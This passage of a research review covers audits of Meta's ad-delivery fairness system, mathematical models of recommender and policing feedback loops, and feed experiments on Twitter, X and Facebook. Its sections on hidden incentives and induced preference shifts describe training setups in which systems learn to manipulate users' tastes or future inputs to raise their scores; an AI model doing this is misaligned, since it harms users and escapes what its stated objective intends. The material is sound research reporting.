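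The researchers ran six ads, for golf, insurance, a financial product, two public universities from their earlier audit, and a hair product they expected to reach mostly Black women. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter file, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, and the researchers again inferred viewers' race from their location. They tested each ad three times for race and three times for sex, for a total of 36 pairs.

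Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

This comes closest to the experiment that outside auditors had been unable to run. The rule for choosing the audience changed, while the ad, the budget, the makeup of the audience and presumably everything Meta had learned from past clicks stayed the same. Most of the racial skew went away, so by this test the rule was a cause. The past clicks may well have been a cause too, because without them Meta would have had less reason to expect Black and white users to respond differently.

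The baseline is the weakest part of the study. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of all their ads that ran with the VRS. They got 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This is partly circular, because ads tend to fall close to their own average. If the VRS had pushed every ad too far in the same direction, it would still have appeared to work well.

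They uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta couldn't match every voter to an account. From the audience sizes Meta reported after matching, they estimated that 43% of the matched users were Black and 45% were men, very close to the baseline. The hair-product ad is convincing even without a baseline, because its audience fell from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black when it carried the housing label.

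Another weakness is that the two copies of an ad may have faced different competition, because they ran on different random audiences to keep them from bidding against each other. But competition is unlikely to have favored the same copy in all 18 race tests.

The result also eases a concern about BISG's errors. In the earlier tests on North Carolina voters, nearly half of the people BISG labeled Black were white, so a system that balances the labels could leave a gap between the actual racial groups. Imana and colleagues used voters' self-reported race from the voter file and still found that the gap shrank.

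### Weaker results for job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, and no legal target applies to those ads. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad with the job label and with the credit label.

| Label on the hair-product ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With the employment or credit label, the variance stayed above 10%, close to the result without any label. Meta says it uses the same system for all three categories, so it may have set the system to tolerate larger gaps where nobody would penalize it. The test used a single ad unrelated to jobs or credit, so real job ads could get different results. But Meta chooses how strongly the system corrects a skew, and the lumber and supermarket job ads that started much of this research would get the weaker correction.

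Education ads get no correction unless the advertiser mislabels them. Six of the 18 race tests used the university ads, and the VRS brought the variance below 10% in those too. This could matter in the Equal Rights Center's case because Meta already has a technique that reduces this kind of skew.

### Fewer people reached, at a higher price

Across the 36 pairs, the VRS cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person by 12.02%. For example, an advertiser who would otherwise have reached 1,000 people for $20, or 2 cents each, would reach about 902 people at 2.2 cents each.

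In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, the platform paid for fairness out of its own revenue. Under Meta's VRS, advertisers pay for it, and the people who no longer see the ad are also worse off. Advertisers can't tell how much the VRS costs them, because Meta doesn't report the bids it makes for them or the VRS's adjustments.

The simulation had also shown a risk of leveling down. Suppose an ad reaches 600 Black users and 400 white users from an evenly split audience. The platform could change this to 500 and 500, or to 400 and 400. Both have a variance of zero if everyone sees the ad once, but the second helps nobody because it only reduces the number of Black users who see the ad.

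Imana and colleagues found some of this in real ads when they examined the six pairs for the hair-product ad. In four pairs, both of the groups compared lost viewers when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a corresponding number. The settlement doesn't prevent the same thing from happening to an ad for an affordable apartment, where losing viewers matters more than it does for a hair product. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that an ad's total views not fall, and they suggest that Meta change how it prices these ads so that the company bears part of the cost.

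### What the legal targets leave out

The targets are based on ad views rather than the number of people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues point out that a platform could show an apartment ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance would be zero, even though 99 more men than women would have seen the ad.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it gets a thousand views or a million. The department says the VRS operates on all housing ads, but it has to meet the 10% limit on race for only 81% of those with at least 1,000 views. Meta could in principle meet this target even if the 19% of ads over the limit were the ones with the most views.

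To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and views. The ads got 1.3 billion views in total. Exempting the largest 19% of them would exempt 78.9% of the views, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. The stricter 5% limit allows 39% of ads to miss, and exempting the largest 39% would exempt 90.3% of the views. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, and housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones. They recommend separate targets for large and small advertisers, which would prevent Meta from exempting only the largest ads.

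The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's compliance as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a table with each ad's eligible audience, its actual views by group, and the variance Meta calculated. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the totals with the targets, which would catch an arithmetic error but not a false count of who saw an ad. Guidehouse had no disaggregated data for the reporting period, so it created a synthetic dataset covering ten days of delivery to supplement its analysis.

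Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and has not disclosed how much. If an auditor's own test ads gave different results, Meta could blame the noise. Imana and colleagues doubt that the precaution is worth it. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same guess about that person's race.

The first two reports found that Meta was meeting its targets, as Austin wrote in updates in July and December 2023. Tests by Imana and colleagues support this finding for housing ads. These tests are better evidence than the reports because the researchers bought the ads themselves and worked out race from voter records, though they relied on Meta's figures for sex.

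### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also used the same six ads to compare the VRS with splitting the budget among groups. They ran one $20 ad with the VRS and four $5 ads aimed separately at white men, white women, Black men and Black women.

In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. So fairness doesn't require the VRS's higher costs. Imana and colleagues don't explain why splitting works better. One possible reason is that the VRS, as they observed, took a few hours to have any effect. In a one-day test, it has to offset the skew from those hours, while the split ads are balanced from the start. If so, the VRS might do better in ads that run for weeks.

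Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, since one group may cost more to reach than another. Most advertisers also have no list of people's races. Meta limits targeting for housing, job and financial ads, which makes it harder for advertisers to balance their audiences. Its *Special Ad Categories* also rules out bid multipliers for these ads, so advertisers can't do manually what the VRS does for them.

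These rules are justified because an advertiser who can target Black women can also exclude them. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budget between groups itself, without ever showing the groups to the advertiser. Meta already estimates users' race for the VRS and sells tools that divide budgets automatically.

In January and February 2025, Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign, the state agency's Google Search ads for small-business owners. Google allowed the agency to target men and women separately because the ads offered information about taxes, grants and support rather than jobs, housing or credit. Their split, which also covered users whose sex Google didn't know, reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting each sex alone. Ignoring sex altogether would have cost even less but left the skew in place.

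The trial complements the tests on Meta because the agency worked with a real budget and Google's uncertain labels, while Imana and colleagues used clean voter records and ads created only for the experiment. But the trial covered only one campaign in one state, and Google's labels determined both who saw the ads and whether the audience counted as balanced. If Google is often wrong about users' sex, the real audience may have been less balanced than measured.

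Budget splitting also lets the advertiser decide what a fair audience is. The agency wanted half of its viewers to be women because half of the state's population is. The VRS would have adjusted delivery toward the mix of eligible users on the platform, weighted by how many ads they see. The VRS also can't help groups it doesn't measure. Corpus and Koenecke mention a California campaign for a food-assistance program that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers, and a system that balances only sex and estimated race might not have fixed that.

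Both methods leave the choice of viewers to the platform or the advertiser. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want to see, and acting on the answers. Imana and colleagues suggest letting people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for entertainment and shopping. A woman could then see lumber jobs without first clicking on one. But many people never change their settings, so the default would still determine what they see.

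### After June 27, 2026

It isn't clear what happened when the court's oversight was due to end. The Department of Justice's public page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024, and has not been updated since January 2025. In December 2023 Austin promised that Meta would post further reports on its own page about the system, but no later update appears there. Neither page records an extension, an early end, or a decision to keep or drop the VRS.

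Meta has kept the surrounding rules. A month after the deadline, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) still listed housing, employment, and financial products and services as special categories. Under the same update, new ads in these categories with broad or default audience settings now use Advantage+ Audience, Meta's automated tool for choosing an audience, unless the advertiser turns it off. This leaves more of the choice to Meta's software, so it matters more whether anything still corrects that software's choices. The special categories don't ensure that anything does, because they limit what advertisers can do, and Meta could keep them while quietly switching off the VRS.

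Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a list of changes to its ad system through November 5, doesn't mention the VRS, but one of the changes affects auditors. On June 22, five days before the oversight was due to end, Meta stopped reporting ad views by the Nielsen market areas that researchers had used to infer race in North Carolina, and switched to Comscore Markets. Researchers can probably adapt by rebuilding their voter lists around the new boundaries. They could then test whether the VRS still works by running the same ad with and without the housing label. In Imana and colleagues' study, each such pair cost at most $40.

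## Mathematical models and simulations of recommender feedback

The audits of college ads did not show whether each round of ads strengthens the pattern that the next round learns from. Outsiders can't replay a platform's history without this feedback loop, but researchers can remove the loop in mathematical models and simulations. These describe two ways a loop can cause harm. It can distort the data, so that the system misjudges what people want. It can also let the system raise its score by changing what people want, even if its data are perfect.

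### How chance can bury a song

Suppose a music app offers two songs that everyone likes equally, and each starts with one unit of exposure. The app picks a song at random, with a probability equal to its share of the units. The listener clicks, which adds a unit to that song. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn and usually describe it as drawing a colored ball from an urn and putting it back with another ball of the same color.

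The first click is equally likely to go to either song. If song A gets it, A has two of the three units and a two-thirds chance of getting the next click. The chance that A gets both of the first two clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one click each. After 100 clicks, all 101 possible splits, from 100–0 to 0–100, are equally likely. Each new unit changes the shares by less than the one before, so A's share eventually settles, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In one run out of five, one of the songs ends up with less than 10% of the clicks. If the app had shown each song half the time instead, both would have received between 40 and 60 of the first 100 clicks in about 96% of runs.

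The starting data were balanced, the listeners had no preference, and every click in the log was real. Yet someone who looked only at the click totals would conclude that listeners preferred one song. Starting each song with ten units instead of one would help, because A's long-run share would then land between about 29% and 71% in 19 runs out of 20.

*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* applies the same model outside recommendation, to two equally good technologies whose buyers copy earlier buyers. The resulting market share is random.

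How the app turns past clicks into exposure matters too. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a recommendation model in which an item's chance of getting the next click is proportional to its past clicks raised to some power. If A has 60% of the clicks so far, the power makes this difference:

| Power | A's chance of getting the next click | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | The songs share the clicks equally |
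| 1 | 60% | A's share can settle anywhere |
| 2 | 69% | One song eventually gets every click |

In the extreme case, an app would always show the song with the most clicks, so the first click would determine which song it showed from then on. In this model, the feedback loop and the selection rule together produce the skew, and a rule that favors popular songs less strongly can prevent it without better data.

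### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to direct patrols, and some of those records come from patrols it directed earlier. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this feedback with an urn model.

In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two areas and visits one each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of the recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime, the area gets another record. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate, so no prejudice enters the records. The goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

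If the two areas have the same crime rate, the software behaves like the music app, but more slowly because many visits find no crime. Its long-run estimate is random and depends on how many records each area started with, so it never shows that the rates are equal. An officer who chose areas by flipping a coin would eventually collect enough data to show that they are.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose visits find crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. When the areas have equal numbers of records, the next record comes from B with a probability of 0.11 / (0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. This is more than B's current share of 50%, so B's share tends to rise, and the same is true at every other share.

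"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. In this model, B's count grows roughly as A's count raised to the power 1.1. In a typical run that starts with one record each, B wouldn't have 90% of the records until there were tens of billions in total. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few records would matter more than the difference in crime.

The drift is faster if old records expire, as they do in real policing software. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures for the two Oakland neighborhoods that had the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, one of the neighborhoods should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In the simulation, it ended up with nearly all of them.

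Residents' own reports make a large difference, because they come in regardless of where the officer goes. If the software gives reports and patrol records equal weight, the paper's formula gives area A, with its 10% crime rate, 46.4% of the patrols, close to its correct share of 47.6%. So the runaway result depends on the system having no data except what its own decisions produce, a condition that a social media feed comes closer to meeting than a police department does.

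Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If officers go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the records they make in the first and 10% of those they make in the second. With equal crime rates, each area then contributes 9% of what constant patrols would have found there (0.9 × 0.1 for the first and 0.1 × 0.9 for the second). Giving records less weight the more often officers patrol the area has the same effect without discarding any.

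They tested the correction on PredPol, a program used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, by filtering the records it received without changing the program itself. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the share of patrols varied wildly from run to run. With the filter, it fluctuated noisily around the correct value. Since only the filter had changed, this showed that the loop was a cause. However, the correction depends on records reflecting true crime. If officers record more of the crime they see in one area than in another, the filter won't correct for that.

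### Retraining on clicks the recommender influenced

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates users with tastes of their own, which an urn model lacks. Each simulated community has 100 people whose preferences never change. At each step, every person picks one item they haven't picked before. People know fairly well what they will enjoy, but they are also more likely to pick items near the top of the recommender's list.

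The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had perfect information about how much each person would enjoy each item. The four common kinds based their recommendations on overall popularity, the items' attributes, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past choices. The researchers measured how similar two people's behavior was by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one of them had picked. Two people who each picked ten items, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33.

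Some similarity between users is good, because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. Recommenders trained only once made similar users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender would have, and then the difference faded. When the recommenders were retrained at every step on all the choices so far, the excess similarity kept growing, with no corresponding increase in users' enjoyment. Users who enjoyed their items less than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to have become more like their neighbors in behavior.

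This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the feedback loop, since both versions used the same recommenders. However, the recommenders that trained once had 50 steps of initial data, while the others had only ten. In a preliminary test, a reweighting method similar in spirit to the policing correction made users' behavior less alike and increased their enjoyment, which also suggests that the distorted data caused at least part of the problem.

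### When tastes change too

People's tastes change, partly because of what they see. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a person's interest in an item drifts without limit toward obsession or aversion. They first assumed that the system shows the same item forever, to separate the person's reactions from the recommender's choices.

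They prove two results about this case. The first is that interest will eventually pass any given limit if, roughly, it always has some chance of rising when it is high and some chance of falling when it is low. Even an interest that moved up or down by coin flips would meet this condition. The second is that interest goes to one extreme and stays there under stronger conditions: each step is limited in size, and interest rises on average when it is high and falls on average when it is low.

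In the simplest version, each showing changes interest according to the rule

next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

where *k* and *b* are fixed numbers that describe the person. If *k* is positive, interest normally grows exponentially. If *k* is between −2 and 0, it settles at a steady level. Take *b* as 0 and a starting interest of 1. After 20 showings, interest is 6.7 if *k* is 0.1, but only 0.12 if *k* is −0.1. The recommender does exactly the same thing in both cases, and the sign of *k* decides whether there is a problem at all. The paper has no estimate of *k* for real people, which would take experiments on live feeds.

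Jiang and colleagues then compared recommenders in a simulation of the worrying case. One user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Roughly, clicking an item strengthened the user's interest in it and ignoring it weakened that interest, by an amount that differed between items. The user's interests drifted faster with a recommender that was given their exact current values than with two standard methods that had to estimate them from clicks. They drifted slowest with random recommendations. Under every system except the random one, the recommendations and the user's top interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

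Better data would therefore have made things worse. Adding noise to the accurate recommender's estimates didn't reliably help either. A little noise sped up the drift, because it led the system to items whose appeal grew faster, and only larger amounts slowed it down. The best remedies were to keep trying items at random and to keep adding new ones, so that the system didn't show any item too many times. Even these failed for the recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept showing the same kind of item.

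### An objective that rewards changing people

The fastest drift came from a recommender that ignored the user's current interests and showed the items whose appeal changed fastest. It also got the most clicks over the long run. Optimizing for long-run clicks could therefore lead a system to choose the same items.

Suppose a feed shows a user one post a day, and the user clicks on half of the varied news stories it shows. If the feed switches to angry political posts, the user clicks on 30% of them on the first day, but develops a taste for them and clicks on 60% from then on. A system that maximizes today's clicks will show news, because 0.5 expected clicks is more than 0.3, but one that maximizes clicks over ten days will show the political posts, which get 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7 expected clicks, compared with 5 for news.

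Both systems could have perfect data and make perfect predictions. Discarding or reweighting records, as in the policing example, wouldn't change what the ten-day system does, because its behavior doesn't come from an error about the user. Its objective rewards clicks that it produced by changing the user's taste. The change needn't be bad, and the calculation would be the same if the user had come to like jazz.

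This suggests a simple safeguard, rewarding a system only for its present performance. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that this safeguard can fail. The paper studies systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs, such as which users show up or what those users like. It calls such an incentive hidden if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it, and revealed if it does.

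One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A program that always cooperates gets 0 points per round, and one that always defects gets −½. The researchers wanted a program that maximized only its immediate reward, so they counted cooperation as a failure, since it means the program has given up reward now to improve its future situation.

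With ordinary training, programs that counted only the current reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated, particularly when there were many copies and frequent replacements. Copies that happened to cooperate put themselves in a better position, so they scored higher when the outer loop compared them and survived. The outer loop had selected for long-run results, although no program was rewarded for them.

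Even without an outer loop, programs trained with Q-learning, a standard method, and also set to ignore the future kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. A program that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it can overestimate the reward for cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who like the top story come back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender predicted clicks better and learned faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The simulation shows that a training method can increase such shifts while the stated objective stays the same. It doesn't show that real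 recommenders cause them, because the researchers built the shifts into the simulation.

They proposed moving each copy to a different simulated environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its actions would go to another copy. This brought cooperation down to near its original level in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't work well in the news recommender.

So the written objective can leave out some of what training rewards. An engineer who looked only at the formula for the current reward would have concluded that training would not reward these programs for affecting the future.

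### Estimating how a recommender will change its users

Instead of trying to hide the incentive, engineers could estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before launching it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
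2. Train a model to infer the user's changing preferences from those choices.
3. Use the model to simulate how preferences would change under the new recommender.
4. Compare the result with changes that seem relatively safe, and penalize the recommender for departing from them.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses two standards for safe preferences: the user's initial preferences, and what those preferences would have become if the user had seen random recommendations. Changes under random recommendations are called "natural" preference shifts.

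Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They compared a recommender that maximized only immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many steps. Each score below is the sum, over a simulated run, of how well the chosen items fit a user's preferences.

| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
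|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first two recommenders had the same simulated users and the same measure of engagement, but one counted engagement further into the future. The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items were worth nothing to users when judged by their original preferences. The recommender with the shorter horizon also shifted users' preferences, though less.

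The penalty reversed this. The penalized system predictably did well on the last two rows, since it trained on them. Its engagement of 5.28 is 30% below what the long-horizon system achieved without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company might not accept it. The penalty could also discourage good changes, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music.

Those results used the simulated users' true preferences. With preferences estimated from the records instead, the penalized system still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the estimates overstated the manipulative, unpenalized system's total score, putting it at 8.91 when it was really 6.33.

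The experiment's design also rewarded manipulation. The simulated users chose more predictably when their preferences were near certain points, so shifting their preferences toward those points raised engagement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings won't always have this property.

Some commercial recommenders are already optimized over long horizons. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders commonly show whatever is most likely to get brief engagement, but also describes work at Spotify to optimize listening over months. The Spotify team based its method on the idea that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by helping listeners form recurring habits with particular items. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that training on early signs of long-term engagement improved both engagement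 and retention in live tests. Neither result shows manipulation, because people also return to services that serve them well, and retention alone can't distinguish the two.

### Newer simulations and language-model users

Recent simulations have more realistic users, though their results still depend on the researchers' assumptions about people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, lets users decline recommended content to limit how far their opinions drift, which the user in Jiang and colleagues' model could not do.

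*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used real Amazon shopping records and Last.fm listening records to simulate two years with eight kinds of recommender, each retrained monthly. The simulations varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. By the end, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly, while the effect on individual Amazon shoppers was mild. Amazon purchases as a whole, however, became more concentrated. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did.

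They also found that each person's consumption became less varied over time, which they attribute to the feedback loop. But this happened at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either popular with everyone or ones they had often chosen before, and choosing this way may well narrow a person's consumption even without a recommender.

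Other researchers have simulated users with language models instead of hand-written rules. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists several simulated social networks of this kind and notes evidence that language models can reproduce some patterns in people's survey answers.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. Each simulated shopper had a memory of its recent choices and a profile, based on a real customer's purchase history, that it periodically updated. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every shopper a list, the shopper picked one item, and the recommender retrained on the results.

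The main comparison was between older recommenders, which score each item separately, and generative ones, which produce a short code for an item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The generative recommenders generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied and made different shoppers' recommendations converge more slowly, but the range of codes they produced still narrowed over time. Codes based on which items people bought together narrowed more than codes based on what the items were, and larger models continued to recommend more niche products.

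So the design of the recommender affected the loop even when the starting records and the shoppers' instructions were the same. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a language model that gives plausible answers about one purchase may not change its tastes the way a person would over 15 rounds. Yang and colleagues also required every shopper to choose something in every round, but a real customer who is tired of the recommendations can search for something else or leave.

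## Field experiments on social media and video feeds

Simulated users react however their designers program them to, so researchers have also changed the feeds of real social media users to see how they react. Most of the large experiments concern American politics, and the harm they usually measure is affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing party. Participants rate that party on a scale from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 degrees (very warm).

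Many of the experiments compare a platform's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. A chronological feed is a useful baseline because it doesn't predict or maximize anything, although it favors accounts that post often.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users in February 2023. Around that time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random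 order.

| Outcome | Engagement feed minus chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing party | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
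| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, 0.47 would mean the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the chronological one. GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with broadly similar results, so the differences don't depend only on how participants read the tweets.

People valued the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall but valued its political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The ranking therefore did well on its objective while it selected political tweets that people were less likely to say they wanted.

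The two feeds differ in more than the ranking rule, because Twitter's engagement feed also draws on accounts a person doesn't follow. Some of the extra anger may come from that larger pool of tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after Twitter became X, in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account and chose which posts to like and whom to follow based on a fixed description of an imaginary person. X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did. The algorithmic feed did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed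 fewer of them to accounts with right-leaning personas. Because the users were simulated, the audit measured only exposure and not any effect on people's opinions.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed with a different objective. Participants had rated roughly 20 tweets and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers scored the answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then selected each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This is a cleaner test of the selection rule because the person and the pool of tweets stay the same, but it doesn't completely isolate the objective, since the survey answers are new data.

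This stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, and it left readers happier. Part of that improvement results from the study's design, because people reported in the same survey how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, and someone upset by a tweet would probably have said no.

The drawback is that the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that gave people the political posts they asked for might therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

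This problem may be avoidable. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more from their own side. A real platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find polite ones from political opponents that people would be glad to read.

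### Three months with a chronological feed

Participants in that study reported their feelings about each tweet right after reading it. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, they randomly assigned some consenting users to chronological feeds from September 24 to December 23 and left the others with the usual ranking.

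The people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But the researchers found no significant change in their polarization or other key political attitudes. Andrew Guess called the evidence for effects on attitudes and behavior away from the platforms "limited" (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months also had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

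The increase in untrustworthy content counts against the view that ranking is to blame for misinformation. A chronological feed shows what people's friends and chosen accounts post, and judging by these figures, Facebook's algorithm was filtering out some of the untrustworthy posts.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook's algorithm was not operating normally. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the News Feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March.

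Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. So for every 100 units of such content in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. Undoing a 24% drop would raise that to about 78. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment had started 40 days before the election. It suggests that the emergency changes explain a considerable part of the difference but not all of it.

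The original paper says that a different ranking system could have given different results. This partly answers the objection, but readers would still have assumed that the study tested one stable algorithm. The changes also matter for the findings on attitudes, because if Meta had temporarily made the usual feed cleaner, people who switched away from it would have had less to gain. The lack of an effect would then be weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking.

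### Switching the algorithm on

Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological feed.

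| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

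Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. After seven weeks, people who had been switched to the algorithm answered much like people who had used it all along. Switching it on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events combined. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

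Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow, which would be an example of the deployment loop in real people. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts then appeared in the users' chronological feeds too. The researchers checked the chronological feeds of people they had switched to the algorithm and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later switches the algorithm off still follows the same accounts, which would explain why neither this experiment nor Meta's found an effect from switching it off.

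The explanation is weaker because participants had chosen their original feeds. People who turn off an algorithm may differ from those who keep the default and react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not adjust for personality. The group used to test switching the algorithm on was also fairly small, with 1,206 people.

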